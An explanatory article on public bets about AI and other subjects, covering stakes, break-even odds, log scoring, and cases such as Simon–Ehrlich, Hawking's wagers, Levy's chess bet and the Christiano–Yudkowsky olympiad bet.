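# Public bets on AI capabilities and outcomes

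## What a public bet contains and how to read its odds

A public bet on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between named people that anyone can read, in which who pays whom depends on what AI systems do, or how they affect the world, by a certain date. Researchers, writers and economists have made such bets since 1968. An early one concerned chess programs and ran until 1978; later ones concern conversation, mathematics, economic growth and human survival. One side, the capability optimist, expects AI to reach the stated level by the stated date, while the other, the capability skeptic, expects it to fall short. Neither label implies a view on whether the result would be good.

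### The parts of a bet

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) describes about the simplest bet possible. John bets Mary $5, at even odds, that it will rain next Monday. They don't entirely trust each other, so they write the bet down and each give $5 to Frank, a third party. On Tuesday, Frank gives the winner the $10.

This example has most of the parts of a public bet. The proposition, the statement to be judged true or false, is that it rains. The deadline is Monday. Each side's stake, the amount it pays if it loses, is $5. Frank holds the money in escrow, meaning he keeps it until the bet is settled. He presumably also acts as adjudicator, the person or body that declares the result, though Hanson then suggests that a bank could hold the money and pay a local meteorologist to judge.

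John and Mary's bet has no resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who has won. It doesn't specify where it must rain or how much. Nobody will care when the stake is $5, but in a bet on AI the result can depend on such details. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, argued about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students, by 2025. They started from the rules of an existing challenge, but Yudkowsky then noticed that those rules required the developers to release their program openly before the contest began. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky objected that this clause could make the proposition fail even if the capability existed, and he restated his forecast to cover the capability alone. His objection was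 that the letter of the terms, what they literally require, could differ from their spirit, the disagreement they exist to test.

Payment can rest on trust. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who has made several bets of this kind, writes in *Long Term Bets* that he mostly just confirms the terms by email. A joint investment account gives the winner some protection but locks the money up. For people with very little trust in each other he points to Long Bets, a registry that takes both stakes as donations at the start and later pays the winner's chosen charity. (Bets that run for decades need further clauses, on escrow and inflation for instance.)

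The last part is the public record. Long Bets requires people to use their real names so that they take personal responsibility for their opinions. A prediction there becomes a bet only when someone challenges it with an argument of their own, the predictor accepts the challenger, and the two agree on stakes.

An unpaid prediction has no second party, and its author risks only embarrassment. A prize pays whoever achieves a stated result, but doubters collect nothing if no one does. In a prediction market, many traders buy and sell claims such as "$10 if it rains on Monday". The current price serves as a running collective estimate of the probability, so a price of $3.20 corresponds to a 32% chance of rain.

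### Break-even probability

The stakes need not be equal, and when they differ they carry information. Suppose one bettor stakes *a* on the proposition being true and her opponent stakes *b* on its being false. If she gives the proposition a probability *q*, she expects to win *b* with probability *q* and to lose *a* otherwise:

expected gain = *q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *a*

This comes to zero when *q* equals

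*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

which is her break-even probability: her own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Above it the bet looks profitable to her, and below it she should refuse.

In an invented example, Ada bets Ben that by 31 December 2030 a robot will assemble a flat-pack wardrobe, unaided and in under two hours, in a home it has never entered. Ada stakes $100 and Ben stakes $300. Her break-even probability is 100/400, or 25%. She privately puts the chance at 40%, so she expects to gain 0.40 × $300 − 0.60 × $100 = $60.

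Ben wins if no robot manages it. He breaks even if the chance of failure is 300/400, or 75%, which is the same as a 25% chance of success. He puts the robot's chances at 15%, so he expects to gain 0.85 × $100 − 0.15 × $300 = $40. Both of them can expect a profit, even though the bet only moves money between them, because they disagree and the stakes put the break-even probability between their two estimates.

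Ada would have declined the bet at equal stakes, because the break-even probability would have been 50% and she gives the robot a 40% chance of succeeding. This limits venues such as Long Bets, where both parties put up the same amount (*Long Bets by Confidence Level*, 2019). The break-even probability there is always 50%, ignoring investment income. Ada and Ben could not bet against each other on Long Bets, even though their estimates differ by 25 percentage points, because both think the robot will probably fail.

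An observer who sees only the stakes can't tell that Ada's estimate is 40%. The bet shows only that she gives the robot at least a 25% chance and that Ben gives it at most 25%. Ada would accept the same terms whether she thought the chance was 26% or 95%. Hanson includes this qualification in his main example, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries dismissed his 1915 theory of continental drift. Hanson writes that if Wegener had offered to bet at 1-4 odds, he would in effect have claimed "at least" a 20% chance of vindication, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. It is easy to drop the "at least" when retelling such an offer.

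Dropping it also leads readers to misjudge people who lose bets. If 2030 passes without the robot, Ada pays $100, but she never said the robot would come. She thought she would probably lose, and took the bet because the odds were good. The loss is weak evidence against her estimate of 40%, though it would be strong evidence against an estimate of 95%. Readers can't tell from the stakes which estimate she held.

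Refusals can narrow the range. If Ada takes the bet at $100 against $300 but turns it down at $100 against $100, her probability should lie between 25% and 50%. This approach goes back to Ramsey (1931), who proposed in *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, to measure degrees of belief by the odds a person will accept on a bet. It works cleanly only for someone who cares only about expected money, and Hanson grants that a bet also reflects attitudes to risk and whatever the bettor already stands to gain or lose. A refusal is probably weaker evidence than an acceptance, because people have many reasons for not wanting to bet.

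### Scoring forecasters without money

If both sides simply state their probabilities, there is no need to infer anything from stakes. What they need is a rule for deciding, afterwards, who did better and by how much. The usual choice is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 100% scores 0, the maximum, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity.

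Metaculus, a forecasting platform, builds all its scores on the log score. Its *Scores FAQ* shows why a simpler rule, awarding points equal to the probability given to the actual outcome, fails. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast is about 17%. Under the simpler rule, that forecast scores 0.72 on average, while a claim of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast averages −0.45, against −0.54 for the 5% claim and −0.51 for a claim of 30%. Statisticians call a rule like the log score "proper" because reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

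The log score also penalizes misplaced certainty heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. Other proper rules are less severe. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so the choice of rule matters. Du favors the log score because it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, and because it can be read directly as an amount of information.

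Christiano and Yudkowsky used it in that way, and no money changed hands. Christiano gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which is again only a bound, and a log score needs a number, so Christiano announced that he would treat it as 16% flat. In base 2, where the unit is the bit, the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

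if an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if none does: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

The amounts are unequal because a gold medal would have surprised both men, and Christiano twice as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to state a higher probability in advance if he had one. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have stood to gain about 1.9 bits and Christiano about 0.4.

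These bits convert back into stakes. A commenter on the post imagined both men starting with 1,000 units of play money, with Christiano risking 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. The break-even probability is 37/370, or 10%, which lies between their forecasts. If Yudkowsky wins, he ends up with twice as much as Christiano, and a ratio of two to one is one bit. If Christiano wins, he ends up with about 8% more than Yudkowsky.

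In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level results, but the IMO certified only Google's, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Yudkowsky won his bit, and a later comment under Christiano's post notes that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Christiano first wrote that an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader thought that far too strong and suggested a factor nearer 1.05, since neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano largely conceded the point. The reader seems right, because one bit correctly measures how the two forecasts did on this event but is a poor guide to how the two men will do on the next.

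Luck also affects how a bet turns out. Christiano noted beforehand that four yearly contests gave an AI four chances at an easy exam. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) later argued that the five out of six problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. That is a fair criticism of how much the medals added to what people knew in June 2025, but it does little to defend the 8% forecast from 2021, since it implies that the capability had arrived even earlier.

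### Why people bet in public

Defenders of public betting argue that it commits a speaker to a claim precise enough to be proven wrong. Almost any outcome could be consistent with "AI will soon rival mathematicians", but a prediction that AI will win an olympiad gold medal by 2025 can be checked. Important questions can be hard to make this precise. Christiano lists questions that he and Yudkowsky cared about more, such as whether one can extrapolate trends in AI and whether progress in crowded fields is continuous, but reports that they could not pin down a disagreement on any of them. They settled on olympiad mathematics, which he describes as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

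The other claim is that bets leave a record. Kevin Kelly, who founded Long Bets with Stewart Brand in 2002, writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the registry keeps a public roster to encourage responsibility in making predictions. Such a record needs to cover many questions, because scores on individual questions, as Metaculus warns, are not very informative. Log scores suit a long record because, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, the scores for independent events can be added into a single total. Few people have made enough public bets on AI for a total to mean much, so the claim about commitment is the stronger of the two for now.

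Both go back, in their modern form, to Hanson's paper *Could gambling save science*, which he wrote for a 1990 conference and published in the journal *Social Epistemology* in 1995. Hanson wanted to reform academic science. He argued that scientists get publications, grants and tenure by telling a good story that insiders like, and that a reviewer who backs a bad idea or buries a good one risks nothing personally. He thought a better system would give credit to people who supported a surprising claim before others accepted it, and more credit for being right with a small minority than with the crowd. It would also have to penalize people for being wrong, or clever academics would support everything. A bet at odds has all these properties, so he proposed using actual bets.

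He could cite precedents. Around 1651, a group of chemical physicians shut out by the established medical schools challenged their rivals to a bet, with 300 florins deposited by both sides. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, each side would treat half, and they would count the funerals in each group.

Hanson's own version was a market he called "idea futures". Anyone could trade on a scientific question, funders could subsidize the questions that interested them, and journalists would report the price as the expert consensus. Traders would earn reputation scores from their public records. In the Wegener example, geologists could no longer dismiss the theory by ignoring or ridiculing it. They would have to leave the odds at 20% or bet money to lower them. Hanson wanted people to bet only on claims they insist that others accept, not on every idea they suggest. He thought token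 sums would be enough, and wrote that even a very cautious person could risk $10 a year.

Researchers have since tried the market on a small scale. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) traces the first market on whether psychology findings would replicate to a conversation in a bar, in which one of the researchers brought up Hanson's paper. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) describes a later market whose traders predicted very well which of 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science* would replicate. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) had objected that most traders run no experiments and so contribute only opinion. The 2018 result partly answers this objection because the traders' opinions evidently contained information, although the replications were needed to show that.

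The evidence from replication markets is weaker support for a bet between two people about AI, because those markets pooled many traders on questions that a planned experiment would soon answer. Hanson calls a two-person bet "a very thin market". He answers the worry that science resolves too slowly by saying that traders can sell their positions long before the verdict, but this does not help two people who have promised to pay each other in ten years. Their stakes also don't amount to a consensus, as neither Ada nor Ben believes the 25% figure from their bet.

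## Famous bets outside AI and what settled them

The best-known public bet between two scholars was between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich, on the price of metals. It ran from 1980 to 1990, and the loser paid promptly, but people still argue about what the result meant. Simon and Ehrlich had only a private agreement, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking and his opponents, so the bettors themselves had to decide when one of them had lost. Some similarly famous later bets went through the Long Bets registry, including Warren Buffett's on hedge funds and Martin Rees's with Steven Pinker on a biological disaster.

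### Five metals

Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He expected a growing population to exhaust the planet's resources and push up their prices. Simon, an economist, thought high prices would end scarcity because people could profit by finding more of a material or inventing a substitute. In *Social Science Quarterly* he offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials outside government control would not rise "in the long run". He let Ehrlich choose the materials, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

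Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980, for a $1,000 basket. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. According to Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

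The payment depended on how far prices moved, so a break-even probability doesn't describe the bet. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, since prices can't fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as a short sale, a trade that profits when an asset's price falls, with Simon selling Ehrlich's basket. Suppose Simon had thought the basket had a 90% chance of falling to $800 and a 10% chance of tripling to $3,000. He would have expected to win the bet but to lose $20 on average, because 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $2,000 = −$20.

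All five metals became cheaper after inflation, so Simon won. Our World in Data, comparing annual averages, puts the falls at more than 60% for tin and tungsten and roughly 20% for copper, with nickel and chromium only slightly down. The bettors must have used different figures, because the $576.07 check Ehrlich mailed Simon in October 1990 implies an average fall of 57.6%, which the annual averages could not produce even if tin and tungsten had become worthless. Simon also wins on the prices usually quoted for the bet, which have chromium going from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound (a real fall of about 40%) and tin from $8.72 to $3.88 (about 72%).

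Without the inflation clause, Simon would still have won, but he would have collected only about $330. US consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over the decade, so a metal that became 20% cheaper in real terms cost about a quarter more in dollars.

Ehrlich sent the check with a sheet of metal prices and no note, according to *The Bet* (Weeks, 2014), a review of Paul Sabin's book on the episode. He did not concede the argument. "The bet doesn't mean anything," he said afterwards, according to the environmental writer Donella Meadows. He compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually but called that a minor point.

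Ehrlich's complaint about the measure is sound, though it is hard to have much sympathy for him because he picked the metals himself. The two men disagreed about scarcity but bet on price, which was a proxy for it. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) lists other influences on metal prices, including the business cycle, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in mining countries. Ehrlich's most alarming predictions had also been about food, and Our World in Data finds it unclear why he agreed to bet on metals. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought renewable resources more important but went along with the bet.

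Bets on AI, like bets on resources, usually need a proxy because nobody can measure "intelligence" or "scarcity" directly. Bettors can write down beforehand what each of them will conclude if the proxy goes against them. If Ehrlich considered metal prices a minor point, he should have said so in 1980.

### Who would have won in other decades

Kiel and colleagues asked whether Simon had been right or just lucky. They took US Geological Survey prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2008, adjusted them for inflation, and simulated the bet from every possible starting year, buying equal dollar amounts of each metal. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year windows, with an average gain of 12.8% on the basket. Over 84 windows of 25 years, he would have won 59.5%, with an average gain of 15.0%. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him.

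Kiel and colleagues conclude that it is better to be lucky than good. Their figures show that the result depended heavily on the dates, but they support Ehrlich less than they appear to, because the ten-year windows overlap. Neighboring windows share nine years, and a century holds only ten separate decades. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, gave Simon five of those ten decades. Our World in Data scored each metal separately by decade and also found a nearly even split.

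The average gain also depends heavily on which years are included. In a working paper a year earlier, with data only to 2007, Kiel and colleagues had put it at 10.5%. Adding one more window, from 1998 to 2008, raised it to 12.8%. If nothing else in the data changed, this implies that the basket's real price more than tripled over those ten years. A gain of 12.8% over a decade is about 1.2% a year, so Ehrlich would have won the typical bet, but with a much smaller rise than the steep one he was warning about.

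The longer record is better evidence than any single decade, and it favors Simon's view of metals. Our World in Data finds that the prices of the five metals are not much different from what they were in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If prices fluctuate around a flat trend, a ten-year bet on them is close to a coin toss, so Ehrlich's loss added little to what people could learn from the price history.

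Simon's original offer was about the long run, but the bet ran for only ten years. Its single closing date also left some of the result to chance. On the annual figures, nickel and chromium would both have shown a rise if the bet had ended in 1989. The two men could have kept the ten-year term and reduced the role of luck by splitting the $1,000 into smaller bets with different start and end dates, or by comparing averages over several years.

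### The rematch that Simon refused

On 12 May 1995, Simon claimed in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved. He offered to bet again, inviting environmentalists to wager on whether "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse, as The Scientist's *Notebook* reported. Three days later Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, responded by offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends they had chosen, predicting that all of them would worsen over ten years.

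The list included carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, sulfur dioxide emissions in Asia, cropland per person, firewood per person in developing countries, the area of virgin tropical forest, deaths from AIDS, and the wealth gap between the richest and poorest 10% of humanity. For temperature, they compared the average of 2002–2004 with that of 1992–1994, which reduces the influence of any one unusual year.

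Simon refused, replying in the *Chronicle* that he was not offering to bet on particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer. Schneider, writing in the American Physical Society's newsletter in 1996, thought this absurd, since a thinning ozone layer is plainly a loss of environmental welfare. Simon defended his position with an analogy to the Olympics. He said he would bet that the athletes' performances would improve, while his opponents wanted to bet on the weather and the condition of the track.

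Simon's boast in the *Chronicle* covered environmental welfare, so Schneider had reason to expect him to defend it. But Simon's challenge covered only material human welfare, and nitrous oxide in the air is at most a cause of harm to that. According to Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again*, Simon had two further reasons to decline the bet. He thought governments often caused environmental damage by interfering with markets, so a worsening trend would not necessarily count against his theory. He also believed that some kinds of damage grow while a country is poor and shrink once it is rich, so conditions could worsen for ten years and still improve in the long run.

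Desrochers and colleagues also worked out how the refused bets would have ended. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their count in a blog post, *Truth Serum*: by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets, Simon would have won one, and three were too uncertain to call. At $1,000 per bet, Simon would have lost $10,000 overall. With later data, he would have won three and lost nine. But on the measures he said he would have preferred, such as life expectancy, food supply and fish consumption including farmed fish, he would have won nearly all and lost only on skin cancer. Average life expectancy, for instance, rose by 2.6 years over the decade, to 68.7.

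Each side proposed indicators on which it was likely to win even if the other side's general outlook was correct. Caplan points out that wealthy people burn almost no firewood, so Simon too should have expected firewood per person to fall, which left no disagreement to bet on. Caplan argues that "the epistemic force of a bet comes from mutual consent", and that anyone can draft terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them. That seems right, and it applies equally to Simon's list. Refusing such terms is poor evidence that someone doubts his own view.

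Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend of thirty years, argues that the second list was closer to the real dispute. Clean air and a stable climate are public goods, which nobody buys or sells, so a bet on commodity prices can't test whether people are degrading them. Ehrlich had told the author that in 1980 he knew too little economics to appreciate how markets drive commodity prices down. The tribute also claims that Ehrlich "in many respects" won, which is harder to accept because his opponent never agreed that the bet he would have won addressed the question.

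### Hawking's insurance policy

Stephen Hawking bet on physics for fun and often lost. On 10 December 1974 he bet Kip Thorne, a theoretical physicist at Caltech, that Cygnus X-1, a strong source of X-rays in our galaxy, was not a black hole. National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018) reports that both men were fairly certain it was one. Polchinski, who saw the bet on Thorne's office door as a student, adds in *Memories of a Theoretical Physicist* (2017) that both wanted it to be one.

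Hawking bet Thorne that Cygnus X-1 contained no black hole above the Chandrasekhar limit, the greatest mass a white dwarf star can have, about 1.4 times that of the sun. He staked a year of *Penthouse* against four years of the British satirical magazine *Private Eye*. In *A Brief History of Time*, Hawking wrote that he had done a lot of work on black holes, and it would all be wasted if they did not exist, but then he would at least have the consolation of winning. According to the handwritten card, which the magazine *Vice* transcribes, Hawking "desires an insurance policy" and Thorne likes to live dangerously without one.

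If a year of either magazine is worth the same, Hawking's break-even probability was 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. But he could have accepted those stakes while thinking there was only a 5% chance that Cygnus X-1 was something other than a black hole, because he was hedging. The bet paid out in the situation where he would otherwise be worst off. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, paying more than the average loss without expecting a fire. An observer who knew only the stakes therefore couldn't infer that Hawking put the chance at 20% or more.

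Thorne's side of the bet is more informative. He too had built his career on black holes, so the bet added to what he already stood to lose, and he needed to be at least 80% confident for it to look worthwhile. Hanson's caution that a bet reflects whatever the bettor already has at risk therefore applies to each side separately. The card handles this problem well because its terms state Hawking's interest. Few bettors include such a statement, though it takes only one sentence.

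According to Thorne, Hawking conceded in 1990 by breaking into Thorne's office and leaving his thumbprint on the card. Mounting evidence had persuaded him. In a later edition of *A Brief History of Time*, he wrote that the situation with Cygnus X-1 had changed little since the bet, but that other observations had greatly strengthened the case for black holes. Astronomers were slower to commit. *Spectroscopic Binaries and Collapsed Stars* (2018) mentions a 1992 review that still used the word "candidates" but described Cygnus X-1 as almost definitive. Cygnus X-1 is now widely accepted as a black hole of about 20 solar masses, according to *Fifty Years After the Discovery of the First Stellar-Mass Black Hole* (Jiang, 2024).

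### A concession without agreement

The outcome of a later Hawking bet is less clear. On 6 February 1997, Hawking and Thorne bet John Preskill, another Caltech physicist, that black holes destroy information. Hawking had shown in the 1970s that a black hole slowly evaporates by giving off radiation, and he argued that this radiation would carry no trace of whatever had fallen in. Preskill compared the problem to burning a volume of an encyclopedia. Under quantum mechanics, someone with enough skill could in principle reconstruct the text from the flames and ashes, and he thought the same should be true of a volume thrown into a black hole.

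*The Entropy of Lost Bets*, a blog post about the wager, quotes the more technical written proposition that when a pure quantum state collapses into a black hole, the state at the end of evaporation will always be pure as well. A pure state is one described as completely as quantum mechanics allows, so if the final state is pure, no information has been lost. The losers owed the winner an encyclopedia, "from which information can be retrieved at will".

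The day before, Hawking had conceded a 1991 bet against Thorne and Preskill about naked singularities, which are regions of extreme gravity outside any black hole. Preskill writes in *Black Hole Bets* that Hawking conceded "on a technicality", because such singularities turned out to be possible under very special conditions. The three immediately signed a new version that required the singularities to form under generic conditions, so that the wording matched what they had meant to bet on.

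The information bet was precisely worded but included no way of finding out the answer. At a conference in Dublin on 21 July 2004, Hawking presented a new argument that information survives after all, conceded, and handed Preskill a baseball encyclopedia. Three days later, Preskill (2004) wrote in *On Hawking's Concession* that he did not understand the argument well enough to summarize it. He took the prize because refusing would have made no sense, though he wasn't sure he agreed with Hawking's reason for giving it. Thorne, who had bet on Hawking's side, wanted to study the paper first and later refused to concede. According to Nautilus, he was probably right, since physicists found a new difficulty in 2012 that reopened the paradox.

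The winner was unconvinced by the argument that won him the bet, and one of the two losers denied having lost. *The Entropy of Lost Bets* discusses what could have settled the matter properly. A quantum theory of gravity that preserved purity would not be enough, because physicists would still need some reason to think it described our universe. The bet had no adjudicator or agreed test, so it ended when one party changed his mind. Hawking had held the opposite view for nearly thirty years, and his concession is good evidence of what he believed in July 2004 but much weaker evidence about black holes. Anyone who uses a conceded bet to support a scientific claim should check whether the loser conceded to a result or to an argument.

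## Bets settled by a contest, in chess and in mathematics

Hawking's bets had no agreed test, so they ended when he changed his mind. A contest produces a score on a known date, so bettors only have to agree beforehand which contest counts. Two of the best-known bets on AI took this form. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Christiano and Yudkowsky made the other bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

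### Levy bets on himself

In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, attended a conference on AI at Edinburgh University. At a cocktail party he beat John McCarthy, the Stanford professor who coined the term "artificial intelligence", in a friendly game. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy said that he wasn't strong enough to beat Levy himself, but that a program would be within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

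This was a lot of money for Levy, who was earning £895 a year, as Ginger_GM, in *The History of Computer Chess*, reports. More AI researchers joined later: Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Edward Kozdrowicki of the University of California, Davis. Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* has the stake more than doubling, and ChessBase's *Computer chess history* puts the total at £1,250, or nearly 17 months of Levy's 1968 pay. (Levy also valued the original £500 at $1,250, so the same number turns up in two currencies, and some retellings mix them up.)

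The stakes appear to have been equal, which makes the break-even probability 50%. Levy was far more confident, writing in 1973 that he would clearly win in 1978 and would still win if the bet were extended by ten years.

According to ChessBase, McCarthy and Michie predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. In Levy's account, McCarthy made the much weaker claim that a computer would beat Levy, who did not become an International Master until 1969. How wrong McCarthy was depends on which account is correct, because a program first beat Levy in a match after 21 years and a reigning world champion after 29.

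Levy could prepare for his opponents, and the bet gave him good reason to, whereas Simon could do nothing about the price of tin. The result of Levy's bet would therefore depend on how well he played as well as on the programs.

### The matches of 1977 and 1978

Levy had no serious challenger for most of the decade. He saw no point in playing a formal match against a program before 1977 because "none of them were good enough", as he wrote in a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Then Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, began doing well in tournaments against people. Levy faced it in a two-game match in April 1977. After he won the first game he could no longer lose the match, so they did not play the second. The same thing happened in December against Kaissa, a Soviet program. In August 1978 he also beat the program MacHack.

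The last match began on 26 August 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, days before the bet ran out. Levy was to play six games against Chess 4.7, a successor to Chess 4.5. The program ran on a Cyber 176, one of the most powerful computers of the time. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records the moves.

In the first game, the program gave up a knight for an attack on move 12 and reached a winning position, but Levy outplayed it in the ending and drew after 64 moves. He then won the second game with Black and the third with White. That gave him 2½ points, so he needed only one draw from the remaining three games to reach 3 out of 6. A tied match was enough, because he would lose the bet only if a program beat him.

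Levy had played quietly until the fourth game, avoiding the sharp positions in which calculation matters most. In that game he tried the Latvian Gambit, a risky opening in which Black offers a pawn on the second move. According to Ginger_GM, Chess 4.7 was searching nine or ten plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), and Levy lost after some small mistakes. He went back to quiet play in the fifth game and won, which ended the match at 3½–1½. Some accounts give 4½–1½ because they count the sixth game, which the programmers forfeited.

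Levy won clearly, but he changed his mind about the machines. He wrote afterwards that his 1968 assessment had been correct, but that this opponent was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible". The first and fourth games were better evidence than the final score of where chess programs were heading, and Levy seems to have read them that way.

So many people asked Levy whether his opponents had paid that he answered in a newsletter for computer-chess researchers in February 1979. The Chessprogramming wiki reprints the letter. McCarthy, Michie and Papert had all paid promptly and with good grace. Kozdrowicki, by then at the Aerospace Corporation in California, had not paid, and Levy wrote that Kozdrowicki had refused to respond positively to several telephone calls and letters. Only Levy's side is on record. Nobody had put the money in escrow, so Levy could do little except name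 Kozdrowicki in print.

### Two bets on one endgame

Levy also bet on a narrower question, the ending in which one player has a king, a rook and a pawn and the other has only a king and a rook. Whether the extra pawn wins depends on the exact position, and even strong players get it wrong. At a computer tournament in San Diego in 1974, Levy told the programmers of CHAOS, one of the entrants, that they could not within a year make a computer play this ending correctly for both sides, winning every winnable position and drawing every drawable one. They bet him $100 that they could. At the next year's tournament they paid, admitting that they had found the task too hard even to start.

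Levy, "being rather greedy" in his own words, made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the creators of Kaissa, at the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto. Levy staked a case of Scotch against Arlazarov's case of vodka. They named Yuri Averbakh, president of the Soviet chess federation and an authority on endgames, as adjudicator in advance. About a year later Levy learned that he had lost.

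The two bets were on almost the same proposition, but the second opponent knew much more about it. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a Russian paper on the computer analysis of rook endings, published in August 1977. Aaron Futer, who co-wrote it, later wrote up the winning result with Arlazarov. Levy may therefore have bet against a group that had already done much of the work. A stranger's willingness to take the other side of a technical bet is some evidence about the answer, and Levy had learned nothing about the work in Moscow from his easy win against CHAOS.

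Levy also seems to have been thinking about the wrong method. Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, heard him say in the bar in San Diego that computers would never manage this ending. In his room that night, Thompson worked out that a computer could build a table of every possible position with the right move for each, and look up the answer without looking ahead. When he explained this the next day, Levy objected that the ending took too many plies. Thompson replied that the length didn't matter with a table, failed to convince him, and went home to work on endgames for about ten years. Levy's extensive knowledge of how hard the ending was to play gave him little help in judging how hard it was to tabulate.

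### The renewed bet and the defeat of 1989

After the Toronto match, Levy drew an exhibition game against Chess 4.8 in Hamburg in February 1979. Because of the progress he had seen, he declined to renew the bet for another ten years and extended it by only five, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Harry Nelson, a programmer at the laboratory, had worked on Cray Blitz, which won the 1983 world computer chess championship.

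Levy played Cray Blitz in London in 1984 and won 4–0, though the score overstates his advantage. Chessprogramming wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4* says that Albert Gower sat at the board, Robert Hyatt sat in a separate room in London, and Nelson was on the telephone operating a computer in Minnesota. Relaying the moves used about a minute of the program's time per move and introduced errors, and the program lost the second and third games because the hardware failed. Hyatt thought his team would have lost even without these problems, which is believable because he was on the losing side.

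To encourage programmers, Levy then put up $1,000 and the magazine *Omni* $4,000 as a prize for the first program to beat him in a match. Deep Thought won it in London on 12 and 13 December 1989, by four games to none. Bookmakers had taken bets on the match, and according to Peter Jansen, who operated the program, the odds strongly favored Levy. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* notes that Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years and blundered often; he lost the third game in 22 moves.

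No program had beaten Levy in a match before this one, so his 1973 claim that he could also stay unbeaten until 1988 was, strictly speaking, correct. He might have won the ten-year renewal he turned down, but opponents with money at stake would have sent their best program against him in 1988, when he was already badly out of practice.

By 1989 Levy was out of practice, which made the test easier for Deep Thought. The match still showed that Deep Thought was much stronger than Levy as he then played, but it is weaker evidence of how Deep Thought would have done against the Levy of 1978. The mathematics bet had a similar weakness, since the IMO sets new problems every year and some years are easier than others.

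### The dispute behind the olympiad odds

Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about mathematics grew out of a disagreement about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected takeoff to be fairly gradual, with heavy investment and visible economic growth coming first. Yudkowsky thought it could be abrupt, and that the world might look fairly normal until shortly before.

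Part of the dispute was about how much one discovery can change. In a discussion transcript published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questions the gradual view's reliance on the assumption that innovations are small. He says there might be an undiscovered algorithm that can reason about science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about the world, and the size of past innovations may not be much of a guide to it.

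Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a way to bet on their disagreement. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky writes that he first named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on growth and offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the world was about to end. The International Mathematical Olympiad, which students sit every July, was much easier to bet on.

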